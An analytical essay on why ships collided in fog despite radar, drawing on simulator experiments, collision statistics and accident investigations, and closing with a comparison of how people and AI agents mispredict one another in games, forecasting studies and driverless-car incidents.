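Kemp's explanation was that the regulations discouraged turning to port and speeding up, so trained officers had to choose between what seemed natural and what the rules approved. Only one of the seven officers with less than ten years at sea took the quick way out, but all three with more than 26 years did. Kemp suggested that each time the quick way out had worked, it had relieved the officer's anxiety early and so encouraged him to take it again. An officer could not tell from an echo on his screen how long the other ship's watchkeeper had been at sea.

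Kemp was right that each novice's behaviour was more predictable than each officer's, but this does not mean that novices would avoid each other better. Predictability helps only if the two ships' usual manoeuvres are compatible. Ten of 15 novices turned to port for a ship on the port side and nine of 14 turned to starboard for a ship on the starboard side, so in about 43 per cent of random pairs both ships would try to pass behind each other. Their turns could then cancel, as in Kemp's earlier example. For the experienced officers the figure is about 38 per cent.

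Kemp also gave each of 24 experienced officers three encounters that were more complicated. In one, a single ship approached nearly head on from the port bow. Thirteen officers turned to starboard, six turned to port, two sped up, two slowed down and one did nothing. Those who acted did so at distances ranging from 8.7 to 3.3 miles. With three ships on the screen, 20 of the 24 stopped their ships.

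He looked for explanations in personality tests. In the single-ship encounter, extraverts tended to pass unusually close or far away, while introverts tended to pass at intermediate distances. But he formed this hypothesis after his first one had failed, and the results of the three-ship encounter did not confirm it at the usual level of significance. Scores for emotional instability did not predict how many manoeuvres an officer made.

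### Did officers think about each other?

We can learn little about forecasting from Kemp's results, because he controlled the other ship and it never responded to the subject. A subject who reasoned carefully about the other officer would have faced the same encounter as one who thought only about a moving spot. Kemp found the clashes afterwards, by pairing up subjects' decisions on paper. In a live encounter, either subject might have noticed the other's turn and changed his mind, for better or worse.

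The evidence from real ships is mixed. Taussig writes that in Ambrose Channel the *Nespelen*'s radar could show only "small blobs in a line, with a larger blob between them". Calamai went further and assumed a purpose for the other ship, guessing that the *Stockholm* was a coaster about to turn for Nantucket.

The clearest misprediction is in Lloyd's Law Reports' *The "Southport"* (1948), on a collision in fog in the English Channel. Officers on the *Southport* detected the *Finnborg* by radar at about seven miles. They concluded that it was on the opposite course and would probably pass safely port-to-port, and at three miles they turned 10 degrees to starboard. But the *Southport* was steering 275 degrees and the *Finnborg* 68, which is 27 degrees off the opposite course.

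These officers predicted where the echo would go if it carried on, without considering what the people on the other ship could perceive or expected of them. This weakens the argument in one respect, because if officers seldom reasoned about each other's expectations, errors in that reasoning cannot have caused many collisions. But ships can mispredict each other without such reasoning. An officer who extends a line across his screen forecasts that the other ship will hold its course, and he is wrong if its officer has done the same and decided to turn. Common knowledge is useful mainly for describing what the officers had when they could see each other and lost in fog, and much less for describing their reasoning.

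## What later instruments and traffic schemes show about the cause

Kemp's subjects steered simulated ships, and the courts dealt with one collision at a time. Events at sea over the following decades are a rougher test, but they involved many real ships. Plotting became automatic, governments divided busy waters into one-way lanes, and officers got radios and then a device that broadcasts a ship's identity and movements. Each change addressed one of the proposed causes. If officers collided because they plotted badly, automatic plotting should have prevented most of the collisions. If the cause was that the rules gave ships no roles in fog, lanes should have helped. If officers were mispredicting each other, talking by radio should have helped.

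### Counting collisions

Phillips's figures for the Channel show 60 collisions in the eight years to May 1963 and 94 in the next eight, a rise of 57 per cent. *The Circumstances of Sea Collisions* (Cockcroft, 1982) used casualty reports from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, to count collisions worldwide. It covered ships of more than 100 tons on passage in coastal waters or the open sea, but not in harbours or rivers. Lloyd's reported between 57 and 94 such collisions each year from 1956 to 1980.

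The closest matching periods in his figures are 1956 to 1963, with 580 collisions, and 1964 to 1971, with 661, a rise of only 14 per cent. If radar had made officers bolder, collisions should have jumped elsewhere too, though perhaps by less than in a foggy place like the Channel. The difference suggests that much of the Channel's increase had a local cause, and growing traffic is the obvious candidate.

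The worldwide count of collisions held steady while the merchant fleet grew. The number of possible encounters rises faster than the number of ships, so the risk in each encounter must have fallen. But both sets of figures begin after radar had become common, so neither allows a comparison with the years before it.

Cockcroft's records were also incomplete. He had details of only 732 of about 2,000 collisions, and few of these were from the early years, because the papers no longer existed or were almost impossible to get. Visibility was under two miles in 68 per cent of the detailed cases. Lloyd's mentioned poor visibility in just over 40 per cent of the others, but it may have left fog out of its shorter notices. Probably between a half and two thirds of all the collisions therefore happened in poor visibility, although ships spend only a small part of their time in it.

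### Which encounters went wrong in fog

Cockcroft sorted his detailed cases by the angle at which the ships approached. He called an encounter a meeting if each ship was within 5 degrees of the other's bow, and a fine crossing if each was within 15 degrees but at least one was more than 5 degrees off.

| Encounter | Collisions in clear visibility | Collisions in poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 18 | 143 |
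| Fine crossing | 41 | 214 |
| Crossing, within 30° of the bow | 25 | 77 |
| Wider crossing | 83 | 42 |
| Overtaking | 60 | 21 |
| Total | 227 | 497 |

Meetings and fine crossings made up 59 of the 227 collisions in clear visibility and 357 of the 497 in poor visibility. Overtaking accounted for 60 and 21 respectively. If visibility is poor 2 per cent of the time, clear conditions are 49 times as common as poor ones. If ships also meet at the same angles in all weathers, poor visibility raises the risk in a meeting or fine crossing by a factor of 357/59 × 49, or about 300, and the risk in overtaking by a factor of 21/60 × 49, or about 17. Cockcroft estimated a factor of several hundred for meetings and fine crossings, and far less for overtaking and wide crossings.

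All three explanations fit this pattern. Two 15-knot ships that sight each other head on at half a mile have one minute before they collide, whereas a ship overtaking another at a 3-knot difference in speed has ten minutes, so excess speed is most dangerous when ships meet head on. Nearly head-on approaches are also the ones in which a small plotting error can change the side on which the ships appear to be passing. Kemp's officers disagreed most about which way to turn when the other ship was a few degrees off the starboard bow.

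Cockcroft found that when ships collided in fog while meeting or crossing at a fine angle, almost invariably neither had turned appreciably until very late. This suggests that most of these collisions happened because navigators misused radar, either by failing to watch it or by failing to act on it, rather than because two careful officers made early turns that cancelled each other.

Several collisions in fog happened because one ship turned to starboard when the two would otherwise have passed starboard-to-starboard. Cockcroft found the same thing in clear weather, where late turns of this kind were one of three main causes of the 18 collisions between meeting ships. Sometimes the other ship had turned to port. These clear-weather collisions fit Kemp's simulator results and are evidence that losing sight of each other was not the only cause.

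In a Japanese case from January 2013, the fishing vessel *Seihou Maru No. 18* collided with the container ship *Bai Chay Bridge*. According to the JTSB, Japan's transport safety board, the fishing vessel's skipper probably turned to starboard because he thought there was a risk of collision and believed that passing port-to-port was the norm. He had also been watching the container ship only by eye, although its lights were hard to see, and had not checked on radar how its bearing was changing.

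Cockcroft found little evidence that early, substantial turns to port had been dangerous, although the 1972 rules discourage them in fog. He also traced some crossing collisions partly to ships that had turned for a headland or a shoal. An officer on another ship who expected such a ship to hold its course would have forecast its path wrongly, even with good data.

### Automatic plotting

An automatic radar plotting aid, or ARPA, follows each echo and calculates the other ship's course, speed and closest point of approach. Wylie re-examined past collisions as if the ships had carried an ARPA, choosing them at random from those that had gone through a court or an official investigation.

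This exercise can show what an officer would have seen, for instance that the *Andrea Doria* was drifting to the *Stockholm*'s starboard side, but not what he would have done next or how the other officer would have responded. The sample was also unusual because, as Cockcroft pointed out, the few collisions that reach court are usually those where the two sides' accounts differ too much for a settlement.

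Ships that did carry ARPA are a better test. Two ferries that collided in fog off Dover on 6 January 2002 both had it. The *Diamant* was a high-speed catamaran arriving from Ostend, and the *Northern Merchant* was a conventional ferry leaving for Dunkirk. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) described the collision in its *Report on the investigation of the collision between Diamant/Northern Merchant* (2003).

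The *Diamant*'s master and chief officer sat side by side, each with an ARPA in front of him. They began tracking the *Northern Merchant* as soon as it cleared the harbour, and the ARPAs showed that it would pass 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) away. They assumed the ships would pass starboard-to-starboard and kept going at 29 knots.

They were wrong about the side. When the ferries were six or seven cables apart, the *Diamant* was steering 250 degrees, and the *Northern Merchant* was 23 degrees to starboard. The *Northern Merchant* was steering somewhere between 105 and 115 degrees, which put the *Diamant* 12 to 22 degrees to port. The *Northern Merchant* was crossing the *Diamant*'s path and showing its port side throughout. In clear weather they would have seen this at a glance. The ARPA could also display the other ship's course, but the master did not ask for it, the chief officer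 did not offer it, and they relied on the passing distance alone.

The *Northern Merchant*'s master saw on radar that a fast ship, the *Diamant*, was about to pass at 2 cables (about 370 metres). He turned 7 to 10 degrees to starboard, and when that did not help he ordered 20 degrees of starboard rudder. On the *Diamant*'s screen, the *Northern Merchant*'s echo smeared into an arc, as echoes do at very short range. The *Diamant*'s master believed the danger was to starboard and turned to port, so both ferries were swinging south. They came into view of each other at 50 to 150 metres. Based on their earlier courses and speeds, they were closing at about 48 knots, or 25 metres a second, which left two to six seconds. The *Diamant* needed 463 metres to stop. Its bow struck the *Northern Merchant*'s port side. Nobody was hurt.

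Those who blamed the navigators have a strong case here. According to MarineLink, a maritime news site, a court convicted the *Diamant*'s master of failing to keep a proper look-out and to conduct his vessel properly in fog. He also trusted a passing distance that was smaller than the equipment's permitted error. International standards allow ARPA an error of half a mile after three minutes of tracking ships meeting end on, and 0.7 miles for crossing ships. The ferries may have been heading straight for each other from the start, so nobody can say whether this was a radar-assisted collision in Kemp's sense.

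Besides relying on the screen, the *Diamant*'s master counted on the *Northern Merchant* to hold its course, partly because of a supposed unwritten rule that fast craft keep clear of everybody else. The *Northern Merchant*'s officers knew of the same rule and waited for the *Diamant* to keep clear. MAIB interviewed 17 masters, officers and managers from five other high-speed operators, who normally followed the rule and believed that other ships expected it of them. Fourteen of the 17 would not normally slow down in fog.

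The officers on both ships followed the same convention, and the ships still collided. The convention required the *Diamant* to keep clear if there was a danger, but its officers thought there was none. The plot was good enough to reveal the mistake, so the case counts against Morrel's hope that better data would be the remedy. It supports the misuse and misprediction explanations about equally, because the collision required both the unread course display and the wrong forecasts.

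Having separate rules for clear weather and fog also played a part. MAIB thought the *Diamant*'s officers had judged the passing distance as they would in clear weather, and the operator later warned its fleet that officers might subconsciously apply the clear-weather rules in fog. In May 2003 the container ship *P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci*, making 25 knots in poor visibility, collided with the yacht *Wahkuna*, although MAIB reported that each vessel had detected the other by radar at about six miles. MAIB's *Collision between container vessel P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci and sailing yacht Wahkuna* (2003) lists among the causes the yacht skipper's misunderstanding of which regulations apply in fog, and the ship's master's over-confidence in his ARPA and acceptance of a small passing distance.

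### One-way lanes

In a traffic separation scheme, ships going in opposite directions keep to separate lanes, much as cars do on a divided road. The scheme in the Dover Strait became compulsory in 1977. Cockcroft expected that, without lanes, there would be about three meetings between ships going in opposite directions for every overtaking. Lanes can therefore remove about three in four encounters between ships travelling along a channel, and the meetings they remove are the encounters that fog makes most dangerous.

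He credited the schemes with most of the improvement off north-west Europe. Before the Dover Strait had traffic lanes, more than 80 per cent of its collisions happened in poor visibility. The share then fell, though partly because the area had less fog in those years.

Lanes did not make officers better at plotting or slow ships down. MAIB found that ships using the Dover scheme, and ferries crossing it, rarely reduced speed in poor visibility. So collisions fell without the stricter obedience that the British delegates had called for in 1960, which favours the view that the old rules no longer fitted. A lane is what Kemp called a frame of reference. It determines on which side opposing ships pass, so officers don't have to work out another ship's heading first. Lanes also make ships easier to predict, so the result fits the misprediction view as well.

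The result from the lanes is also consistent with blaming the navigators, because lanes reduce the speed at which ships approach each other, so a careless officer has longer to notice a mistake. Cockcroft found that several ships in the lanes still collided in fog while overtaking, and that a third ship was partly responsible in almost every case. Lanes do not remove the difficulty Wylie described, that officers seldom have only one other ship to consider.

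### Agreements by radio

Seafarers came to speak of "VHF-assisted" collisions, as they had of radar-assisted ones, after very high frequency (VHF) radio let officers speak to each other directly. If misprediction caused the collisions, the radio should have helped, because an officer could ask what the other intended to do. *Collisions and Their Causes*, Professional Mariner's review of Cahill's book, lists three difficulties. The officers may not share a language, and neither can be certain which ship he is talking to. They also go on negotiating after the time for manoeuvring has run out, which the reviewer thought the greatest threat.

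The container ship *CMA CGM Florida* and the bulk carrier *Chou Shan* faced at least two of these difficulties when they collided 140 miles east of Shanghai on 19 March 2013. The night was dark with some haze, but visibility was at least four miles. MAIB's 2014 investigation report draws on recordings of what people said on the *Florida*'s bridge.

Half an hour before the collision, the *Florida* and the *Chou Shan* were on course to pass more than a mile and a half apart. The *Florida*'s watch officer then turned 21 degrees to starboard in four small steps to avoid some fishing boats, which created a risk of collision. Under the crossing rule, the *Chou Shan* had to keep out of the way because the *Florida* was on its starboard side.

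A Chinese officer who had joined the *Florida* the day before was on the bridge, learning how things worked. The Filipino officer asked him to call the fishing boats in Mandarin. The *Chou Shan*'s Chinese officer heard the call, realised he could negotiate, and asked the *Florida* to pass behind his ship. The *Florida*'s Chinese officer answered that it would turn back once it had avoided a fishing boat. He told the Filipino officer in English what the other ship wanted, but did not make clear that he had in effect agreed to it.

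The *Florida*'s Filipino officer now relied on the rules and expected the *Chou Shan* to give way, while the *Chou Shan*'s officer relied on the agreement and expected the *Florida* to pass behind him. The *Florida* then turned 15 degrees to port in three steps to give a third ship more room and return to its planned track. The *Chou Shan*'s officer took this for the promised manoeuvre and turned 10 degrees to port himself.

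With less than two miles left, the Filipino officer said the ships should pass port-to-port. His colleague called the *Chou Shan* again and said the captain wanted this, although nobody had consulted the captain. The *Chou Shan*'s officer objected that this would take a very large turn, but he gave in and turned hard to starboard. The *Florida* turned 10 degrees to starboard, briefly went hard to port, and then went hard to starboard. The *Chou Shan*'s bow hit the *Florida*'s port side. Nobody was hurt, but about 610 tonnes of fuel oil spilled into the sea.

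The messages arrived, so the officers did not face the difficulty in Rubinstein's electronic mail game, where messages can get lost. But one of the two people who made the agreement was not steering the ship it concerned. Either forecast would have kept the ships apart if both officers in charge had shared it. This is the clearest case of mutual misprediction among the modern investigations, because the officers had good visibility, working plotters and a rule that plainly assigned their roles.

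The investigators put part of the blame on the use of the radio and part on poor use of instruments. The Filipino officer judged the danger mainly from a list that ranked nearby ships by closest point of approach but did not show their courses or speeds. The list, which had the *Chou Shan* near the bottom, kept his attention on the fishing boats. He also underestimated how long the *Chou Shan* would need to turn.

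MAIB asked investigators in other countries for similar accidents. They sent eight, and in five the officers had negotiated by radio. Because MAIB had asked for accidents of this kind, the figure cannot show how often radio agreements fail. According to MAIB's *Collision between container vessel Ever Smart and oil tanker Alexandra 1*, scanty radio information also contributed to that collision, which happened outside a port, because the tanker's crew relied on it when manoeuvring.

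### Broadcasting identity and course

The Automatic Identification System, or AIS, broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed to everyone nearby. In 2003, MAIB expected AIS to let an officer detect another ship's turn without waiting for the radar plot to catch up, which could take several minutes on early sets. In principle, AIS also restores some shared perception, because an officer whose ship transmits knows what others can see of it. Most large ships have to carry AIS, but naval ships do not.

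The Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* was receiving AIS signals but not sending any when it collided with the tanker *Sola TS* in a fjord north of Bergen at 4.01 a.m. on 8 November 2018. The night was starlit and visibility was good. Norway's accident investigation board (AIBN) describes the sequence of events in *Part one report on the collision on 8 November 2018* (2019).

The frigate was heading south at about 17 knots. The seven people on its bridge had an average age of 22, and two were trainees. The tanker had just left an oil terminal and was heading north. It had its navigation lights on, but it also had strong forward-pointing deck lights on so that the crew could secure equipment.

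While one officer handed the frigate's watch to another, the two discussed whether a brightly lit object near the terminal was a quay, a fish farm or a platform. One of them had selected an AIS symbol there and read the name *Sola TS*, but the other thought the symbol marked a fixed installation. The tanker was barely moving then, so they were nearly right to think it was stationary, but nobody checked again later. The helmsman realised the lights belonged to a ship but assumed the officers knew.

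| Time | Distance apart | On the tanker | On the frigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:57:25 | 2,720 m | The pilot sees a green light that will cross ahead, and asks for the ship's AIS data. There is none. | The officer believes the lights to starboard are a fixed object. |
| 03:59:02 | 1,510 m | The pilot asks the master to flash a signal lamp. | The deck lights make the flashes hard to see. |
| 03:59:21 to 03:59:30 | About 1,300 m | The pilot orders a 10-degree turn to starboard, to show that he is avoiding the frigate. | The officer orders a small turn to port, to leave the object more room. |
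| 03:59:57 | 875 m | The pilot calls the frigate by name, after the traffic control centre suggests who it might be. | The officer answers, but thinks the caller is one of three other northbound ships. |
| 04:00:27 | 500 m | The pilot has twice told the frigate to turn to starboard. | The officer says he will do so after passing the platform. |

The ships hit each other 48 seconds after the last of these exchanges. Seven of the frigate's crew had minor injuries, and the frigate later sank.

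The two turns took the ships towards the same side, as in the radar-assisted collisions, but the officers on both bridges were looking at each other's lights in clear air. Being in sight of each other gives officers a shared perception only if they can interpret what they see. The frigate's officer could not see the red and green lights that would have shown him he was facing a ship, and the pilot could not tell that he had missed them. The turn to starboard was meant as a signal, but it meant nothing to the frigate's officer, who thought he was looking at a platform. The warning reached him by radio, but he interpreted it to fit what he already believed.

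AIBN put more weight on how people used their equipment. It found that the officer in charge had too little experience, that training two people at once had distracted the team, and that nobody on the frigate made much use of radar or AIS to watch the fairway. Nobody on the tanker had plotted the frigate on radar either. Nine of the 15 recommendations went to the navy, mostly on training, competence and procedures. If anyone on the frigate had tracked the lit object on radar, its movement would have shown that it was a ship. Misuse of equipment therefore explains why the mistake lasted so long, and misprediction explains why the tanker's attempts to correct it failed. The case gives little support to the view that the rules were to blame.

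The two most recent British investigations point towards neglect. In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* ran into the tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the Humber Estuary, and one person died, according to MAIB's *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025). The tanker was at anchor, so nobody had to predict its movements. Riviera, a shipping news outlet, reported that neither bridge had a dedicated lookout and that the *Solong* was making about 16 knots.

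The other collision, covered in MAIB's *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* (2026), sank the *Verity* and killed five people in October 2023, inside a traffic separation scheme in the German Bight. According to Port Technology's *Verity sinking in German Bight highlights navigation failures*, the officers on both ships were willing to pass too close, and they acted late and in ways the other ship could not easily notice. The investigators thought that in this case a radio call could have helped resolve the situation earlier. But the *Florida* and the *Chou Shan* collided after two such calls, so whether a call helps depends largely on whether officers talk early enough and whether the person steering takes part. We don't know what the *Polesie*'s officer expected the *Verity* to do. Restrictions on interviewing key witnesses limited what the investigators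 could learn about why he acted as he did, according to Nautilus Federation's *Poor watchkeeping blamed for fatal North Sea Verity–Polesie collision*.

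## Whether people and AI agents misread each other in the same way

The officers in these collisions had trained for the same job under much the same rules, yet they still mispredicted each other. People have less in common with AI agents than those officers had with one another, so mutual misprediction should also be a danger where people and AI agents interact under the same conventions. But the danger may not arise in the way it did at sea, and checking that requires an exact comparison.

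| | Ships in fog | People and AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Both officers know the customs of the sea, such as passing port-to-port | Both act under human conventions, such as traffic rules, taking turns and ways of bargaining |
| New perception | An officer with radar detects what others cannot | The agent uses sensors, or far more text than a person could read |
| Hidden perception | The other officer cannot tell what he has detected, or whether he has radar | The person cannot tell what the agent has taken in |
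| Old model | Each officer forecasts a ship that holds its course or behaves as in clear weather | The person forecasts the agent as if it were human, and the agent forecasts the person from patterns in its training data |

Few people would dispute the table's claims about conventions and perception. The claim about old models needs testing, both for people predicting agents and for agents predicting people. Even if it is true, wrong forecasts do harm only when the resulting actions clash.

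### How people forecast language models

Many AI agents now run on language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. People judge what else a model can do from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make this judgement in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

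People generalised regularly enough that a small program trained on their judgements could predict fairly well, from the text of the two questions, whether someone would revise the estimate. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler method that used only whether the earlier answer had been right scored 0.60.

These habits work for people, because someone who can do a hard problem in a subject can usually do an easy one, but they work less well for language models. Llama-2, for example, correctly worked out a quantity in an economics question and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of the players' positions in a football puzzle but got a nearly identical puzzle wrong. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, Rambachan says that the models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would".

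A more capable model can therefore serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at elementary calculus. A user recognises the first model's limits and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, which it gets right. The user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and it gets the 100 elementary calculus questions wrong.

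Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's likely beliefs about each model matched its actual answers. For users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and the small model Alpaca worst, at 0.466. For users who needed to be 99 per cent confident before relying on a model, the order reversed, and GPT-4 came last.

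The reversal is slight, because in that strictest case all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The small program also only estimated people's beliefs, and nobody observed people using these eight models. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's clear advantage disappeared when mistakes were heavily penalized, because people could not tell where it would fail. Newer models get far more of these questions right, so the test would need to be repeated on them.

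### What people expect when a model is the opponent

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people play a game in which they had to predict what language models would do. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50 and a good answer is about 33. If the others reason that far and choose 33, a good answer is about 22, and so on down to zero. A player's number therefore shows roughly how many steps of reasoning the player expects of the others.

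The 72 students first played against each other, and later against ChatGPT and Claude. They chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose zero rose from 4.2 per cent against people to 15.3 per cent against the models. Of these eleven, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four expected them to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize.

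Both models had actually chosen 50. ChatGPT explained its choice by citing the "centipede game", which is a different game. Students who expected the models to choose zero were wrong by half the scale, but their error happened to cause no clash, because any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50. A student who chose zero, for example, would bring the target to about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

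The order of play also weakens the result. Everyone played against people before playing against the models, so some students may have understood the game better the second time. Excluding the session in which the three-player game against people came first reduces the difference from 6 points to about 4, which is no longer statistically significant. The study also used early models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

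The students who expected cooperation had some reason to. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) tabulates fifteen studies that compare language models with people in games. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In another study, models did worse than people when two players wanted to make the same choice but disagreed on which was best. Two ships that must agree on a side to pass have a similar problem.

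Similar behaviour on the surface can also be misleading. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Like people, every model chose the more expensive product more often when it was presented as a treat.

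According to the theory that the researchers tested, people splurge on treats because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. The researchers tested this on the ten models they could measure this way, varying price and quality separately. Both changes appeared in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt type. A shopper who sees an agent splurge on a treat and infers that it now cares less about price will often be wrong about its next choice. No people took the same test, so the human side of the comparison comes from the theory and earlier experiments.

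Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that models playing the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors used familiar human rules of thumb, such as changing strategy according to how the last round went. But the models applied these rules more rigidly than people do and responded less when the game changed. So an opponent who has learned to predict a model in steady play may predict it wrongly after such a change.

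### How language models forecast people

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered. The textbook answer is the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. People often choose differently, for example by preferring a sure gain to a larger but uncertain one.

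When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its forecasts of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the textbook answer, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The forecasts correlated at 0.61 with people's real choices, so they were informative but much closer to the textbook answer. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to forecast monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

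In a second experiment, the models had to infer what someone liked from that person's choices. GPT-4o's conclusions matched those of human judges almost perfectly (correlation 0.97). People also interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are. So people share at least part of the models' error, and the models' forecasts may seem natural to human readers.

Later tests complicate this picture. Developers first train a model to continue text and then train it further so that people approve of its answers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models from before and after this further training on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games with many rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller.

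The earlier version predicted people's behaviour better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not remove the gap, probably because people in long games retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, while the further training favours behaviour that people approve of. The later version did better when there was no history. It was the better predictor about four times as often as it was the worse one in single-round games, and about twice as often on gambles like Liu's. It also did better in the first round of the long games.

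The further training improved forecasts of gambles, so it cannot fully explain Liu's result. The errors seem most serious where people have a history with each other, and conventions also grow out of such history. However, the comparison shows only which version was better, and many of the pairs came from families such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama, which are not the models behind the best-known commercial assistants.

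In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) used the number-guessing game for a retest on five models from 2024 and 2025. The models played against descriptions of the people in earlier experiments, fifty times for each description. They mostly chose lower numbers than those people had, and the researchers concluded that the models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

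But a good player should choose a lower number than the others, so the number that would have won is a better benchmark. If 17 people choose m on average and the target is a fraction p of the average of all 18 choices, the eighteenth player hits the target exactly by choosing 17pm ÷ (18 − p). The table compares that number with the models' average choices.

| Opponents | Fraction | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
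|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| Students of various subjects | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 0.7 |

Eleven of the twenty choices are too low, so they suit opponents who reason more than these people did. The other nine are too high. Llama's were too low every time, while the two GPT models chose too high in three games out of four. Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly exact in the first game. By this measure the models did misjudge people, but they did not consistently overrate them. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so in some answers the models may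 have been imitating such a person rather than predicting what one would choose.

Evidence also suggests that the gap is closing for some kinds of judgement. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared how people and models judged the expected payoffs of games. Models that reason at length before answering matched people almost as well as one half of the human sample matched the other, though they still disagreed with people about particular games. Estimating a game's expected payoff is also easier than predicting what a particular opponent will do next.

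### Two cases from the road

Driving is closer to the situation at sea, because the parties move, have little time and can hit each other. On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, a driverless taxi run by Waymo hit a pickup truck that another truck was towing. The pickup faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. In February 2024, Waymo explained that its software had predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck had persistently pointed in different directions.

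A human driver who recognises a tow knows that the pickup will go wherever the tow truck goes. Waymo's software detected the pickup but forecast its path wrongly, much as the *Diamant*'s officers tracked the *Northern Merchant* without noticing that it was crossing ahead of them. But the case supports only half of the comparison, because only Waymo's software is known to have made a wrong forecast. The tow truck's driver may have had no particular expectation of the taxis, and there is no sign that he tried to avoid them.

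*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) examines how driving assistance affects the people who use it. The experiment paired 300 people, who drove small robotic cars over the internet towards each other on a single-lane road. Whoever left the road to let the other pass lost time, and so money. Each pair met ten times, and in the long run the natural convention was to take turns giving way.

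Some cars automatically braked before a collision, and others automatically steered off the road at the last moment. Some pairs of drivers could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table gives the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
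| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

An example with made-up values shows why automatic steering ended the turn-taking. Suppose a driver gets 10 points for a clear run and 7 for giving way, whatever the other driver does. If both go straight, they crash and get 0, so each needs to predict what the other will do. With automatic steering, two cars that both go straight swerve at the last moment, and each driver gets 9. Going straight now earns at least 9, so nobody has a reason to give way or to think about the other driver.

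This mechanism differs from the one at sea. Both drivers knew which assistance the other had, so neither had to guess what the other perceived. When both could send messages, they also earned more than pairs who drove without assistance, about 65 cents a round against 56. But they had lost the habit of coordinating. When the experimenters switched the steering assistance off after five rounds in 15 further pairs, the drivers did not start giving way more often. Ten rounds with one partner is a short time to form or lose a custom, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. It does show that a machine can damage a convention among people without misreading anybody.

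### Where AI agents differ from ships with radar

Copies of an AI agent share its errors. Like two officers whose errors always match, they never disagree when they err together, so they may forecast each other well. But every person who meets a copy faces the same error. If two human drivers each have a one in a thousand chance of misjudging an odd towed pickup, and their errors are independent, the chance that both misjudge it is one in a million. For two identical cars in the same situation, the chance is close to one in a thousand. In the Waymo case, the second collision happened within minutes of the first.

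Copying and reading code also allow kinds of agreement that people cannot make. *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, a set of slides for a talk by Conitzer, describes two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise betrays it. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 3. If one player rewrites his program to betray the other, the two programs are no longer identical, so the other program betrays him too and he gets 1 instead of 2. Neither player gains by changing his program.

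The two programs have something close to the common knowledge that officers lacked in fog. A single harmless difference in the code ends the cooperation, though Conitzer describes more tolerant versions. This method does little for a person dealing with one of these programs, because people have no code to show it and usually cannot read its code.

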